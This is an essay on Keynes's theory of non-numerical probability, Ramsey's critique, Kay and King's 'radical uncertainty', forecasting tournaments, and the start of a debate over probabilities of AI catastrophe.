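# Keynes's radical uncertainty and the dispute over AI forecasts

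## Keynes's 1921 theory of probability and Ramsey's objection

Radical uncertainty is uncertainty that nobody can remove by looking something up or by applying a well-founded probability distribution (a list of the possible outcomes with a probability for each). The economists John Kay and Mervyn King popularized the term in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*, but the idea is older. The British economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that many reasonable judgments about the future have no numerical probability, and in 1937 he wrote of such matters that "we simply do not know". Critics of AI forecasting now make a similar case against numerical estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. All these arguments depend on whether every uncertain belief can have a numerical probability.

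On the frequency theory, a probability is a proportion, so the probability of recovering from smallpox is three-quarters if three-quarters of patients recover. This gives a number only where there are cases to count. On the logical theory, a probability is the degree of belief that a body of evidence justifies in a conclusion, so two people who have the same evidence and reason correctly must agree. On the subjective theory, a probability is a person's actual degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Two people with the same evidence may hold different probabilities, as long as each person's probabilities are consistent with one another.

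Also in 1921, the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. A fire insurer with long records faces risk, while an entrepreneur launching a product unlike any before it faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty. Knight sorted situations into these two kinds, but Keynes's theory leaves room for cases in between, where one probability is greater than another although neither has a number.

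### Probability as a logical relation

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) starts from the fact that most arguments people rely on, in science and daily life, are reasonable but fall short of proof. For example, Darwin's evidence supports natural selection without entailing it. Keynes took this support to be a logical relation between two sets of propositions, the evidence *h* and the conclusion *a*, and wrote the probability of *a* given *h* as *a/h*.

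It follows that a statement is probable only in relation to some evidence, just as a place is distant only in relation to another place. New evidence can change how probable a conclusion is, but it does not show that the earlier probability was wrong, because that probability was relative to the earlier evidence. Keynes also held that the relation is objective, writing that "a proposition is not probable because we think it so." A person's circumstances determine what evidence they have, but not what that evidence supports.

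Keynes thought nobody could define this relation in simpler terms. In his view, people have to recognise it directly, at least in the easy cases, and work out the harder ones from there.

### Probabilities without numbers

Most earlier writers assumed that every degree of belief has a numerical value, however hard it may be to find. Keynes rejects this assumption in the third chapter of the *Treatise*. He begins with an apparent counterexample, the underwriters at Lloyd's of London, who would quote a price on practically anything. In August 1912 they charged 60 per cent to insure against Woodrow Wilson winning the American presidency, 30 per cent against Taft and 20 per cent against Roosevelt. These figures add up to 110, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three policies would make 10 per cent whoever won. Such prices can be profitable without measuring anybody's reasoned belief, because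 an underwriter needs only a premium higher than the risk. At most, a premium shows that the probability is below some figure.

Keynes used a 1911 court case to show how a number can be drawn from evidence that does not supply one. A newspaper had run a beauty competition in which readers' votes chose 50 finalists, from whom a judge was to pick 12 winners. One finalist, who had come top in her district, lost her chance because the organisers failed to give her a proper appointment, and she sued. To value that chance, the Court of Appeal accepted an average of about one in four. In Keynes's reading, the court reached this figure by ignoring part of the evidence. Coming top in her district plainly improved her prospects, but nobody could say by how much, and the result also depended on the judge's taste.

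Keynes held that some probabilities have numerical values, chiefly where the possibilities divide into equally probable alternatives, as with dice and cards. He thought others could only be ranked. For example, an artist's characteristic marks on a painting make it more probable that the artist painted it, but it makes no sense to say they make it two or three times as probable. He also held that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked against each other at all.

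To support the last claim, Keynes imagines three sets of experiments, each meant to establish a generalisation. The first set has the most experiments, in the second the experimenters have varied the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and in the third the generalisation is wider in scope. Keynes says that none of the generalisations is the most probable, and that they are not equally probable either, because number, variety and scope have no common scale. His everyday example is a person setting out for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Rain need not be more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not. Keynes says it is then "an arbitrary matter to decide for or against the umbrella", and that the sensible course is to follow a whim and waste no time on the debate.

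An analogy with bookbinding shows how this can be. A book in blue morocco leather and a book in red calf each resemble a book in red morocco more than a book in blue calf does. But there may be no answer as to which of the two is closer, since one matches in leather and the other in colour. Keynes pictured probabilities in the same way, as points on many paths running from impossibility to certainty. Two points on the same path can be ranked, but this may not be possible for points on separate paths. Only one of the paths consists of numerical probabilities.

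A non-numerical probability in this sense has no numerical value, not even an unknown one. The French mathematician Laplace and his followers had held that every conclusion has a probability between 0 and 1, even if we don't know it. Keynes replied that they had confused two kinds of ignorance. A person may lack the skill to see what the evidence supports, in which case the probability is unknown to that person. But someone who boards a train without having seen any accident statistics lacks evidence, and the evidence they do have doesn't contain a hidden number. Seeing the statistics later would create a new relation to new evidence rather than reveal the old one.

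The same reply answers the objection that, in the umbrella case, a meteorologist could count the days with a high barometer and black clouds and report how often it rained. Keynes could accept the count and say that the walker did not have it. But if incomparability depends on the state of the evidence, better evidence may end it, and a question with no numerical answer today may have one later. Keynes also did not prove that no method of measurement exists. He pointed out that nobody had proposed one that covered his cases, and he put the burden of proof on those who believed in a single scale.

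### The principle of indifference

An old rule, which Keynes named the principle of indifference, seemed to produce numerical probabilities from ignorance. It makes alternatives equally probable if nothing known favours one over another. If it held without restriction, the walker, who has no reason to think rain more or less likely than no rain, could give each a probability of one half.

The fourth chapter of the *Treatise* shows how careless use of the rule leads to a contradiction. Suppose that someone knows nothing about the colour of a book. It is either red or not red, and nothing favours either side, so the probability of red is one half. The same reasoning gives one half for black and one half for blue. These three alternatives exclude one another, yet their probabilities add up to one and a half.

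Listing the colours separately does not solve the problem, because the answer then depends on how one draws up the list. Someone who does not know the sizes of the countries might reason that a stranger is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France, which makes the British Isles twice as likely as France. Had they started with the alternatives "the British Isles" and "France", they would have judged the two equally likely.

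The difficulty also arises with quantities. Suppose that the specific volume of a substance (its volume per unit of mass) lies between 1 and 3. By the principle of indifference, it is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3. Density is the reciprocal of specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and by the same principle it is as likely to be above 2/3 as below. A density above 2/3 means a specific volume below 1.5, so the specific volume is as likely to lie between 1 and 1.5 as between 1.5 and 3. This contradicts the earlier result, even though only the way of measuring has changed.

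Keynes kept the principle of indifference but added two conditions. The relevant evidence must bear on each alternative in the same way, and neither alternative may split into further alternatives of the same kind, as the British Isles split into Great Britain and Ireland. Someone still has to judge which evidence is relevant. The colours of balls in an urn make no difference to a blind draw, but they do if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin and the person drawing uses a magnet. The restricted principle still works for dice and cards, but it no longer gives a numerical probability when we are simply ignorant.

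### The weight of an argument

Even when a probability has a number, the number may not reflect how much evidence it rests on. Keynes describes two urns. One contains black and white balls in equal numbers. The other contains them in unknown proportions, and each ball in it is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but we know more about the first urn. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability the weight of the argument. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

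Weight is different from the chance that a probability is correct, since on Keynes's theory "one half" correctly states the relation to the evidence for both urns. It is also different from how narrowly an estimate is spread. New evidence can add weight but widen the spread if it rules out the middle values of a quantity and leaves only the extremes.

In his chapter on weight, Keynes doubts that the idea has much practical significance. He thinks it is often wise to gather more evidence before acting, but that at some point the trouble outweighs the benefit, and he admits he can find no principle for deciding when to stop.

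### Doubts about expected value

By chapter 26, on probability and conduct, Keynes had come to think that weight does seem relevant to decisions. He argued there against the rule that one should choose the action with the greatest expected value, which he called "mathematical expectation". An action's expected value is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

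If many probabilities have no number, the rule of multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability often cannot be used. When one good is greater than another but less likely, arithmetic may not settle which to pursue, and a person has to judge the situation as a whole. The rule also leaves out the weight of the evidence. It leaves out risk too, since it makes an even chance of heaven or hell exactly as desirable as guaranteed mediocrity. The usual defence, which Keynes found in the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, was that the rule gives the best results over a very large number of trials. Keynes answered that the theorem behind this defence holds only under conditions that many real choices do not meet.

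He then tried out a formula. Let *A* be the possible gain, *p* its probability, *q* = 1 − *p* the probability of getting nothing, and *w* the weight, which runs from 0 to 1. The expected value is *E* = *pA*. The risk is *R* = *qE*: if a person pays *E* for the chance of *A*, then *q* is the probability of having paid in vain. A "conventional coefficient" takes in weight and risk together:

*c* = 2*pw* / ((1 + *q*)(1 + *w*))

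Multiplying the gain by *c* instead of by *p* gives an adjusted value, *cA*. Compare a certain gain of 1,000 on complete evidence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000,000 on thin evidence:

| | Certain gain | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gain *A* | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Probability *p* | 1 | 0.001 |
| Weight *w* | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected value *E* | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk *R* | 0 | 999 |
| Adjusted value *cA* | 1,000 | about 91 |

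The rule of expected value treats the two as equally good, while the coefficient makes the certain gain worth about eleven times as much. Most of that difference comes from the weight. The allowance for risk, which can never more than halve a value, reduces the long shot from 1,000 to about 500. The weight, set here at *w* = 0.1, reduces it further to 91, but Keynes had no general method for measuring weight. He did not recommend the formula. He doubted that a more complicated function of the probability would solve the problem, and he suspected that deciding what one ought to do may require a fresh judgment that cannot be calculated from goodness and probability.

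Keynes tested these doubts on the Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about a coin game. Peter pays Paul one shilling if the first head comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if on the third, doubling with each further toss. Each possible length of game adds half a shilling to Paul's expected value, and the game has no maximum length, so the total is infinite. Yet no sane person would pay a fortune to play. Keynes partly accepted the usual explanations, including that Peter could not pay and that extra money matters less to someone already rich. Apart from these, he thought, the size of the risk is the main thing that deters Paul.

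Keynes still thought it could be reasonable to act on slight evidence. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had argued that our ignorance of the far future leaves us unable to say that any action is even probably right. Keynes objected that Moore had shown a lack of certainty and mistaken it for a lack of probability. He used the principle of indifference to argue that if one of two actions does more good in the near future, and we know of nothing that distinguishes their distant effects, there is a probability in its favour.

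### Ramsey's reply

The most influential criticism came from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher then in his early twenties. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, begins by denying that Keynes's logical relations exist. Keynes supposed that people can perceive these relations, at least sometimes. Ramsey reported that he could not, and he suspected that nobody else could, given how little people agree about them. If probability were a matter of logic, the simplest pairs of statements ought to be the easiest to judge, yet people cannot say what relation holds between "this is red" and "that is blue". He compared this to a situation in which everyone knew the laws of geometry but no one could tell whether a given object was round or square.

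Ramsey proposed to measure the strength of a belief by what a person will stake on it, treating belief as a readiness to act. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks that one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who could confirm it. The less sure the traveller is, the farther he will go to ask. Suppose that reaching the right town is 100 units better than reaching the wrong one, and that the traveller would accept at most 20 units of inconvenience to ask. Asking removes the risk of losing 100 units, so the traveller's probability of being wrong must be 0.2, and his degree of belief in the road is 0.8.

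Bets measure a person's degree of belief more directly. Ramsey called the method "fundamentally sound" but listed its faults: an extra pound means less to the rich, some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may itself change someone's opinion. To avoid these problems, he sketched a system based on a person's preferences among whole courses of events rather than on money. He did not claim much precision for the result and compared working out its mathematics in full to calculating seven decimal places when only two are valid.

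The betting method also explains why degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose Anna believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow, and also to degree 0.6 that it will not. She will then pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays £1.20 and exactly one ticket wins, so she loses 20p whatever the weather. Had her two degrees of belief added up to 1, the bookmaker could not have guaranteed her a loss in this way. Ramsey therefore saw the laws of probability as laws of consistency, which extend ordinary logic to partial belief.

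On Ramsey's view, the principle of indifference is not part of logic, so its paradoxes are no longer a problem for logic. A person may begin with any expectations about what will be drawn from an urn, provided that they are consistent. But if one person gives an event a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.9, consistency alone can't settle which of them is being sensible. Ramsey knew this, and assigned the problem to a wider "human logic" that would study which habits of thought lead to true beliefs.

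Ramsey's argument shows that someone who has definite betting odds must keep them consistent, but not that everyone has definite odds about everything. Suppose that Keynes's walker would pay at most 30p for the rain ticket and sell it for no less than 70p, and would set the same prices for the dry ticket. No bookmaker could force a loss on the walker, yet these prices don't determine a single degree of belief. Ramsey's system assumes that a person can compare any two options, an assumption that Keynes's umbrella case was meant to question. Kay and King later rejected it too.

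### What Keynes conceded in 1931

Ramsey died in January 1930, aged 26, and his essay appeared in a posthumous collection the next year. Keynes reviewed it, and Gerrard (2023) reprints the central passage of the review in *Keynes, Ramsey, and Pragmatism*. In that passage Keynes accepts that the calculus of probabilities is a set of rules for keeping degrees of belief consistent. He now thought that the basis of those degrees of belief is part of our "human outfit", perhaps a product of natural selection, and is closer to perception and memory than to the rules of logic. On these points he wrote, "So far I yield to Ramsey—I think he is right."

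This was a large concession, since the objective logical relation had been the foundation of the *Treatise*. But Keynes added that Ramsey had not yet succeeded in separating rational degrees of belief from belief in general, and that calling induction (reasoning from observed cases to new ones) a useful mental habit does not fully explain it. He wrote nothing about betting odds or about whether every degree of belief has a number.

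Historians disagree about how much of his theory Keynes kept after Ramsey's objection. Bradley Bateman holds that Keynes adopted Ramsey's subjective, measurable probabilities, and cites the use of expected values in the *General Theory*, Keynes's main work of economics, published in 1936. Anna Carabelli and Rod O'Donnell hold that he kept the essentials of his logical theory. Jochen Runde thinks that he gave up the logical relations but still believed that only some probabilities are measurable. Gerrard, whose view is close to Runde's, objects to Bateman that the chapter in question never mentions mathematical expectation. Gerrard also argues that a system of beliefs can be consistent without being fully numerical, so Keynes could accept Ramsey's account of consistency without accepting his numerical measurement of belief. Gerrard's reading fits the wording of the review better than Bateman's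 does, though an argument from what Keynes left out cannot be conclusive.

Others deny that Keynes ever changed his mind about the subjective approach. *Boole, Ramsey and the Keynes-Townshend exchanges on subjective probability* (2018) bases this argument on his letters of 1937 and 1938 to Hugh Townshend. Cingolani, in *The Treatise on Probability and Keynes critique of "the classics"*, a conference draft of December 2025, follows the economist Michael Brady in holding that Keynes's non-numerical probabilities were ranges between two numbers, and that Ramsey had misunderstood him. The letters do at least show that Keynes kept one idea from 1921. Gerrard records that Keynes told Townshend in 1938 that he connected the premium people demand for bearing risk with probability, and the premium they put on holding ready money with what the *Treatise* had called weight.

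## From "we simply do not know" in 1937 to Kay and King in 2020

Keynes wrote "we simply do not know" in defence of his economics. In November 1936 the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published comments on the *General Theory* by Frank Taussig, Wassily Leontief, Dennis Robertson and Jacob Viner. Keynes replied there in February 1937 with *The General Theory of Employment*, in which he dealt briefly with their particular points and then restated the ideas that separated him from earlier economists, including his view of the future. Earlier economists had admitted that businesses face risks, he wrote, but had supposed that anyone could calculate those risks as exactly as an insurer does.

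### The 1937 passage

Keynes thought this assumption did most harm to the theory of wealth, since people accumulate wealth for results that may be decades away. He called a matter "uncertain" when "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever." His examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, "the obsolescence of a new invention", and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. Roulette was not uncertain in this sense, and neither was the draw for Victory bonds, British government bonds that the Treasury repaid by lot. He considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so.

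Keynes's examples range in uncertainty, and he did not say at what point calculation becomes impossible. He also did not rule out reasonable opinions about war or copper. The word "calculable" is consistent with the probabilities without numbers that he had described in 1921, so a person could think war more likely than it was last year without having a figure for it.

People who quote the passage often stop at "We simply do not know." In the next sentence Keynes adds that people still have to act. They therefore do their best to overlook "this awkward fact" and behave as if they had worked out the expected value of each choice, in what he calls a "good Benthamite calculation". (The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had proposed to judge actions by summing pleasures and pains.)

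Keynes lists three techniques that make this possible. For example, a company's directors may have to decide whether to open a copper mine that will operate for twenty years. They can assume that the present is a good guide to the future, and largely ignore changes they know nothing about. They can trust existing opinion, treating today's copper price and the share prices of other mines as a correct summary of the prospects. Or they can copy the majority, hoping that others are better informed.

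Beliefs formed in this way can collapse suddenly. If investors are confident mainly because others are, they have no independent reason to stay confident when some begin to sell. A minor piece of news can then change everyone's opinion at once. Keynes used this to explain slumps. When people distrust their forecasts, they want to hold money, so lenders demand a higher rate of interest to part with it. The same fears usually lower the profits businesses expect from new factories. Investment falls for both reasons, and output and employment fall with it.

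### "Very uncertain" and "very improbable"

Keynes had already described this behaviour in chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, where he says that it would be foolish to attach great weight to matters that are "very uncertain". In a footnote, he warns that this does not mean the same as "very improbable" and refers the reader to the chapter on weight in the *Treatise*. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin is very improbable, but we know the probability is exactly 1 in 1,024. Whether a new patent medicine will still be selling in ten years is very uncertain because there is so little evidence either way, but continued sales need not be improbable.

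In 1921 Keynes doubted that weight mattered much in practice. By 1936 he thought an investor's decision depends on both the most probable forecast and the investor's confidence in it, meaning how likely the investor thinks the forecast is to turn out quite wrong.

He also rejected the idea that someone who knows nothing about a mine's future profits can treat errors in either direction as equally probable and use the average. Equal probabilities based on ignorance lead to "absurdities", he wrote, as his examples of the coloured book and the British Isles had shown. In practice, investors assume that the existing state of affairs will continue unless they have a specific reason to expect a change.

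Keynes thought that the stock market gives expert investors little reason to correct the mistakes of the rest. Suppose that a share is worth 30 and sells for 25. An expert who expects the market to price it at 20 in three months has no reason to buy it now. Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average choice, so each competitor has to guess what the others will guess.

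Keynes thought people would start few new businesses if they relied on calculation alone. Most long-term ventures also need "animal spirits", a spontaneous urge to act. But he also thought that expectations are often steady and that people calculate where they can, so he did not conclude that everything depends on irrational psychology.

### How the phrase became attached to Keynes

The words "radical uncertainty" do not appear in the 1937 article. Over the following decades, most economists adopted subjective probability. Milton Friedman wrote in his textbook *Price Theory* that economists may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle continued to argue that probabilities could not capture uncertainty, but according to The British Academy's *Great Thinkers*, his theories never became a rival to the dominant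 view.

Interest in the idea revived around the financial crisis of 2008, at first under other names. Kay (2007) wrote of "irresolvable uncertainty", and Keynes's biographer, Skidelsky (2011), in *The relevance of Keynes*, of "inescapable uncertainty". In an August 2012 *Financial Times* column, *The other multiplier effect, or Keynes's view of probability*, Kay wrote that Keynes believed business and finance to be characterised by "radical uncertainty". He put the phrase in quotation marks, although it is not in the passage he then quotes. King used the term in his 2016 book *The End of Alchemy*. In *Embrace radical uncertainty*, written while they were working on their joint book, Kay and King again put the phrase in quotation marks, as something that Knight and Keynes believed in.

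Kay also misdated the passage for several years. Kay (2011) and Kay (2016), in *Radical uncertainty*, both place it in 1921, and the 2012 column ties it to the *Treatise*. Kay gives the correct date, 1937, in a 2020 article. The date matters because Keynes conceded several points to Ramsey in 1931. A passage from 1921 would belong to the theory that Ramsey attacked. Since Keynes wrote it in 1937, it shows that he still denied, after those concessions, that people can calculate a probability for everything.

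### Kay and King's argument

*Radical uncertainty* summarises the book Kay had just published with King. It calls uncertainty resolvable if it can be removed by looking something up or described by a well-founded probability distribution, and radical otherwise. A person who is unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania can look it up and find that it is Harrisburg. A card player or a motor insurer cannot look up what will happen, but can derive a probability distribution from the rules of the game or long records of accidents.

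Probability distributions work best when the process behind them stays the same. Astronomers' forecasts don't change the orbits of planets, but an economic forecast can change how people behave. Kay and King explain this contrast using small and large worlds, an idea they take from the statistician Jimmie Savage, one of the founders of modern subjective probability. In a small world, a person can list everything that might happen and decide in advance how to respond. Savage's proverb for this was "look before you leap". In a large world, some possibilities are missing from the list, and people have to cross each bridge when they come to it. *Ambiguity aversion, modern Bayesianism and small worlds* records that Savage himself thought his theory applied only to small worlds. Kay and King complain that economists went on to apply it everywhere.

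In a large world, Kay and King recommend starting with the question "What is going on here?" and looking for the explanation that best fits the evidence, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. From that explanation, people build a "reference narrative", a realistic account of how they expect things to go. A couple planning their retirement, for example, might expect to work until 65, pay off the mortgage and then live on their pensions. A risk is anything that could prevent this, such as a serious illness. A good plan would work well enough in many different futures, even if it is not the best plan for any one of them. Kay gives banks as an example of failing to plan this way. Before 2008, they returned "surplus" capital to their shareholders because holding it looked inefficient, and then had too little when losses came.

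### The Abbottabad raid

Kay and King's main example is Barack Obama's decision in spring 2011 to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. After the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, American intelligence agencies had told their analysts to express confidence as probabilities. Kay relates in *The Point Of Probabilities* that the leader of the CIA team was 95 per cent certain that Osama bin Laden was in the compound. Most others said about 80 per cent, and some said 40 or even 30. Obama replied that it was "50-50" and "a flip of the coin". He later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

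Kay and King think Obama meant that he did not know whether bin Laden was there and had to decide anyway, not that the probability was 0.5. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser take him to have meant roughly even odds. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman objected that 50-50 gives the most weight to the lowest estimates, which he considered the least credible.

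Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single one. Suppose red marbles make up 40 per cent of one urn and 80 per cent of another, and you must draw from one without knowing which. Your chance of drawing red is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.6. They say that a president who hears 40 per cent from one analyst and 80 per cent from another, and finds both equally plausible, should likewise act on 60 per cent.

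The calculation is correct if the two estimates really are equally plausible. But if the president cannot tell which is better, the calculation relies on the principle of indifference, and the answer depends on how one lists the alternatives. Suppose three analysts favour 80 per cent and one favours 40. Weighting the two estimates equally gives 60 per cent, but weighting the four analysts equally gives 70.

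Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that one number is not enough. They want analysts to report separately how far new information might shift the estimate, since this helps a president decide whether to act now or wait. This is close to the practical use Keynes looked for in weight. But they reject the idea that thin evidence should itself make a bet less attractive. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mix of the two. The economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that someone who prefers the known urn whether betting on red or on black seems to think that each colour has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, which is impossible. The contradiction disappears if people can prefer a bet because they know more about it, as Keynes's idea of weight would allow.

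A president may not need an exact probability. Suppose that finding bin Laden is worth 100 units and raiding the wrong house is a loss of 50. The raid then has a positive expected value if the probability that he is there is above one-third. The expected value is −5 at 30 per cent, +10 at 40 per cent and +92.5 at 95 per cent, so the raid is worthwhile at every estimate except the lowest. Kay and King could accept this as a plan that holds up under most of the advisers' views, but it still takes numbers to see that most of the disagreement does not matter.

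The philosopher Quassim Cassam (2021) also treats the case as open to another reading. In *John Kay and Mervyn King*, he recommends comparing Kay and King's discussion with Obama's account in his memoir *A Promised Land*. He also points to David Omand's *How Spies Think* for a view of intelligence work more sympathetic to Bayesian reasoning, in which analysts revise probabilities as evidence arrives.

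### Declining the bet

Ramsey had argued that people with inconsistent degrees of belief could be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Kay and King reply that sensible people decline most bets. Kay wrote in 2020 that such people neither know nor care who will win the 2025 Ascot Gold Cup, and that no bookmaker can profit from their indifference. People also have good reason to distrust an offered bet, because whoever offers it may know more than they do. Kay and King both quote the gambler's father in *Guys and Dolls*, who warns his son that he will lose if he bets a stranger that the jack of spades cannot jump out of a sealed deck and squirt cider in his ear.

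This explains why a refusal to bet need not be irrational. It also means that the odds people accept from others are a poor measure of what they believe. But Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a test in which nobody takes the other side. A person chooses between winning a prize if a certain foreign leader loses power by the end of the year and winning the same prize if an experimenter draws a red marble from an urn that is 30 per cent red. Someone who chooses the first option thinks the leader's fall is at least 30 per cent likely. The experimenter then changes the mixture until the person has no preference, and the percentage of red marbles at that point is the person's estimate of the probability.

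The test assumes that the preference switches at a single mixture. A person might bet on the leader's fall when 20 per cent of the urn is red, bet on drawing red when 60 per cent is, and have no settled preference in between. The result is then a range, as it was for the walker who would buy the rain ticket for 30p and sell it for 70p.

Many decisions are also bets that nobody can decline, because a company that doesn't open the copper mine has still made a choice and may lose by it. Kay had conceded part of Ramsey's point in the 2012 column, where he wrote that people do behave inconsistently and that others in financial markets make money from them.

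### Leaving room for the unforeseen

The science writer Tom Chivers reviewed the book for the website UnHerd in February 2020, in *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (Chivers, 2020). He agrees that bankers trusted their models too much before the financial crisis. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs had said the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation price movements several days in a row. According to the bank's model, such movements should never happen, so the model was wrong. Chivers proposes allowing for error in the model and continuing to use numbers.

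His main example is a forecast of the 2020 Bolivian presidential election by the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found. It gave Luis Arce 31 per cent, Jeanine Áñez 27, Carlos Mesa 23, Luis Camacho 16, and "Someone else or another outcome" 3. The last entry reserves some probability for events that nobody has thought of. Chivers says that whether 3 per cent is enough is an empirical question, which one could study by counting how often earlier elections produced a result that was not on the list.

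Including "another outcome" among the possibilities answers the charge that probabilities leave no room for surprise, but it works less well where surprises make up most of what matters. *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* points out that probability theory needs a complete list of possibilities. Adding "another outcome" completes the list without describing what that outcome might be. Kay's example in 2016 was the smartphone, which Milton Friedman could not have understood in 1976, let alone given a probability. A forecaster in 1976 could have put 40 per cent on "some important device that nobody has imagined", but a telephone company could not have used that figure to decide what to build.

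Chivers also estimates the chance of another global financial crisis in the next ten years, a question to which Kay and King think the sensible answer is "I don't know". He counts about two such crises in the past century, which gives a starting estimate of 20 per cent per decade, to be adjusted for present conditions. That is more informative than "I don't know", but it rests on two cases. A slightly wider definition of a crisis that included a third would raise the estimate to 30 per cent.

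He also argues that vague words protect bad forecasters. "A recession seems likely" could mean 60 per cent or 90, so whoever said it can never be shown wrong. Numbers make it possible to check whether forecasters are calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the events they gave a 70 per cent chance happen. Chivers reads Kay and King as telling people not to use numbers at all, which overstates their position. In a passage of their book quoted in ACCA's *Radical uncertainty* (2020), they accept that for some problems probabilities are "an indispensable guide to solutions". Chivers and the two economists disagree about how many problems are of that kind.

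Another reviewer, in Law & Liberty's *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Lies We Tell Ourselves about the Difference*, accepts the distinction between risk and uncertainty but finds the advice unhelpful, because "I don't know" is no use to someone who asks how much to save for retirement. The reviewer adds that Kay and King choose their examples with hindsight, and that looking for a plan that survives many futures seems to be a form of optimising. Kay answers that such a plan only has to be good enough. But no plan survives every future, so someone still has to judge which futures are worth guarding against, and that judgment depends partly on how likely they are.

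King makes the case again in *Embracing Uncertainty*, a 2025 talk. He criticises that year's British budget for forecasting government borrowing of £67.2 billion in 2030–31, and says the chance of the budget's figures being exactly right is close to zero. This is a fair objection to single-number forecasts, but not to probabilities, which are one way of stating how far off a forecast might be. King also says nobody could have attached a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. A health ministry would have had little use for that probability. It would have wanted to know how likely a serious pandemic was in the next ten or twenty years, and King himself describes pandemics as "possible, even likely".

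### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Tetlock's research tests whether the probabilities people assign to political events contain any information. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, sponsored a four-year forecasting tournament that began in 2011. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes how five university teams competed to submit the most accurate daily probabilities on political and economic questions. One team was the Good Judgment Project, whose best forecasters became known as superforecasters.

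In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts to test whether forecasts lose accuracy when people replace numbers with words. They rounded the forecasts into broad categories that matched common expressions of probability, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

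For example, a forecaster might give one group of events a probability of 65 per cent and another 85 per cent, and the events might happen at exactly those rates. If "likely" replaces both figures and a reader takes it to mean 75 per cent, the reader's figure is off by ten percentage points each time. The usual penalty for a forecast is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Replacing the figures with "likely" therefore adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the average penalty. If the forecaster's distinction between 65 and 85 had been guesswork, the replacement would not have raised the average penalty and might have lowered it.

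This is strong evidence against the view that numbers add nothing to words in politics, and Friedman and colleagues conclude that explicit probabilities are justified even in such a complex field. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), including several of the same co-authors, apply the point to Keynes. They list his 1937 article among works sceptical of probabilities for unique events, and note the reply that every event is unique in some way, depending on the choice of reference class. But uniqueness was not quite Keynes's objection, because he called the weather only moderately uncertain even though tomorrow's weather is unique too.

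The tournament evidence covers a limited range of questions. A four-year tournament cannot score a forecast of the copper price in twenty years. The questions Chivers mentions, such as whether Scott Morrison would cease to be prime minister of Australia before 2021, closed within a year. Organisers also need questions with a clear answer, and Kay complained in 2016 that this makes them "narrow and uninteresting". For example, "How will the Syrian war develop?" becomes "How many Syrian refugees will land in Europe in 2016?" Forecasters can partly answer the larger question by answering many narrow ones, but only if they know in advance which ones will matter.

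Good calibration on short-term questions is some reason to trust a forecaster on long-term ones, since both draw on the same habits of weighing evidence. But it is an indirect reason, because the conditions that make short-term forecasts work may not last. It would take many decades to check directly whether forecasters are well calibrated when they give a 20 per cent chance of a financial crisis in the next decade.

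## The dispute over probabilities of AI catastrophe, 2023 to 2026

People who work on AI risk often state a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened before, and nobody could check a correct forecast of extinction afterwards. Since 2023, economists, bloggers, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about whether such a number means anything and what governments should do if it does not.

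### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argued that nobody can foresee the long-term results of a radical new technology. When printing began, no one really foresaw that it would help bring about the scientific revolution or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen concluded that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific future, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thought that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together.

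Cowen considered the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He replied that the long period of stability most Americans have known is ending anyway, so holding back on AI would not avoid radical uncertainty. He added that holding back would give up the benefits of AI and might let China take the lead. He still supported technical work on AI safety, and had funded some of it.

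Cowen writes of "radical uncertainty" but does not mention Keynes, Kay or King. He appeals instead to an "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)", a reference to Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper, who both doubted that anyone could predict or plan the course of a whole society.

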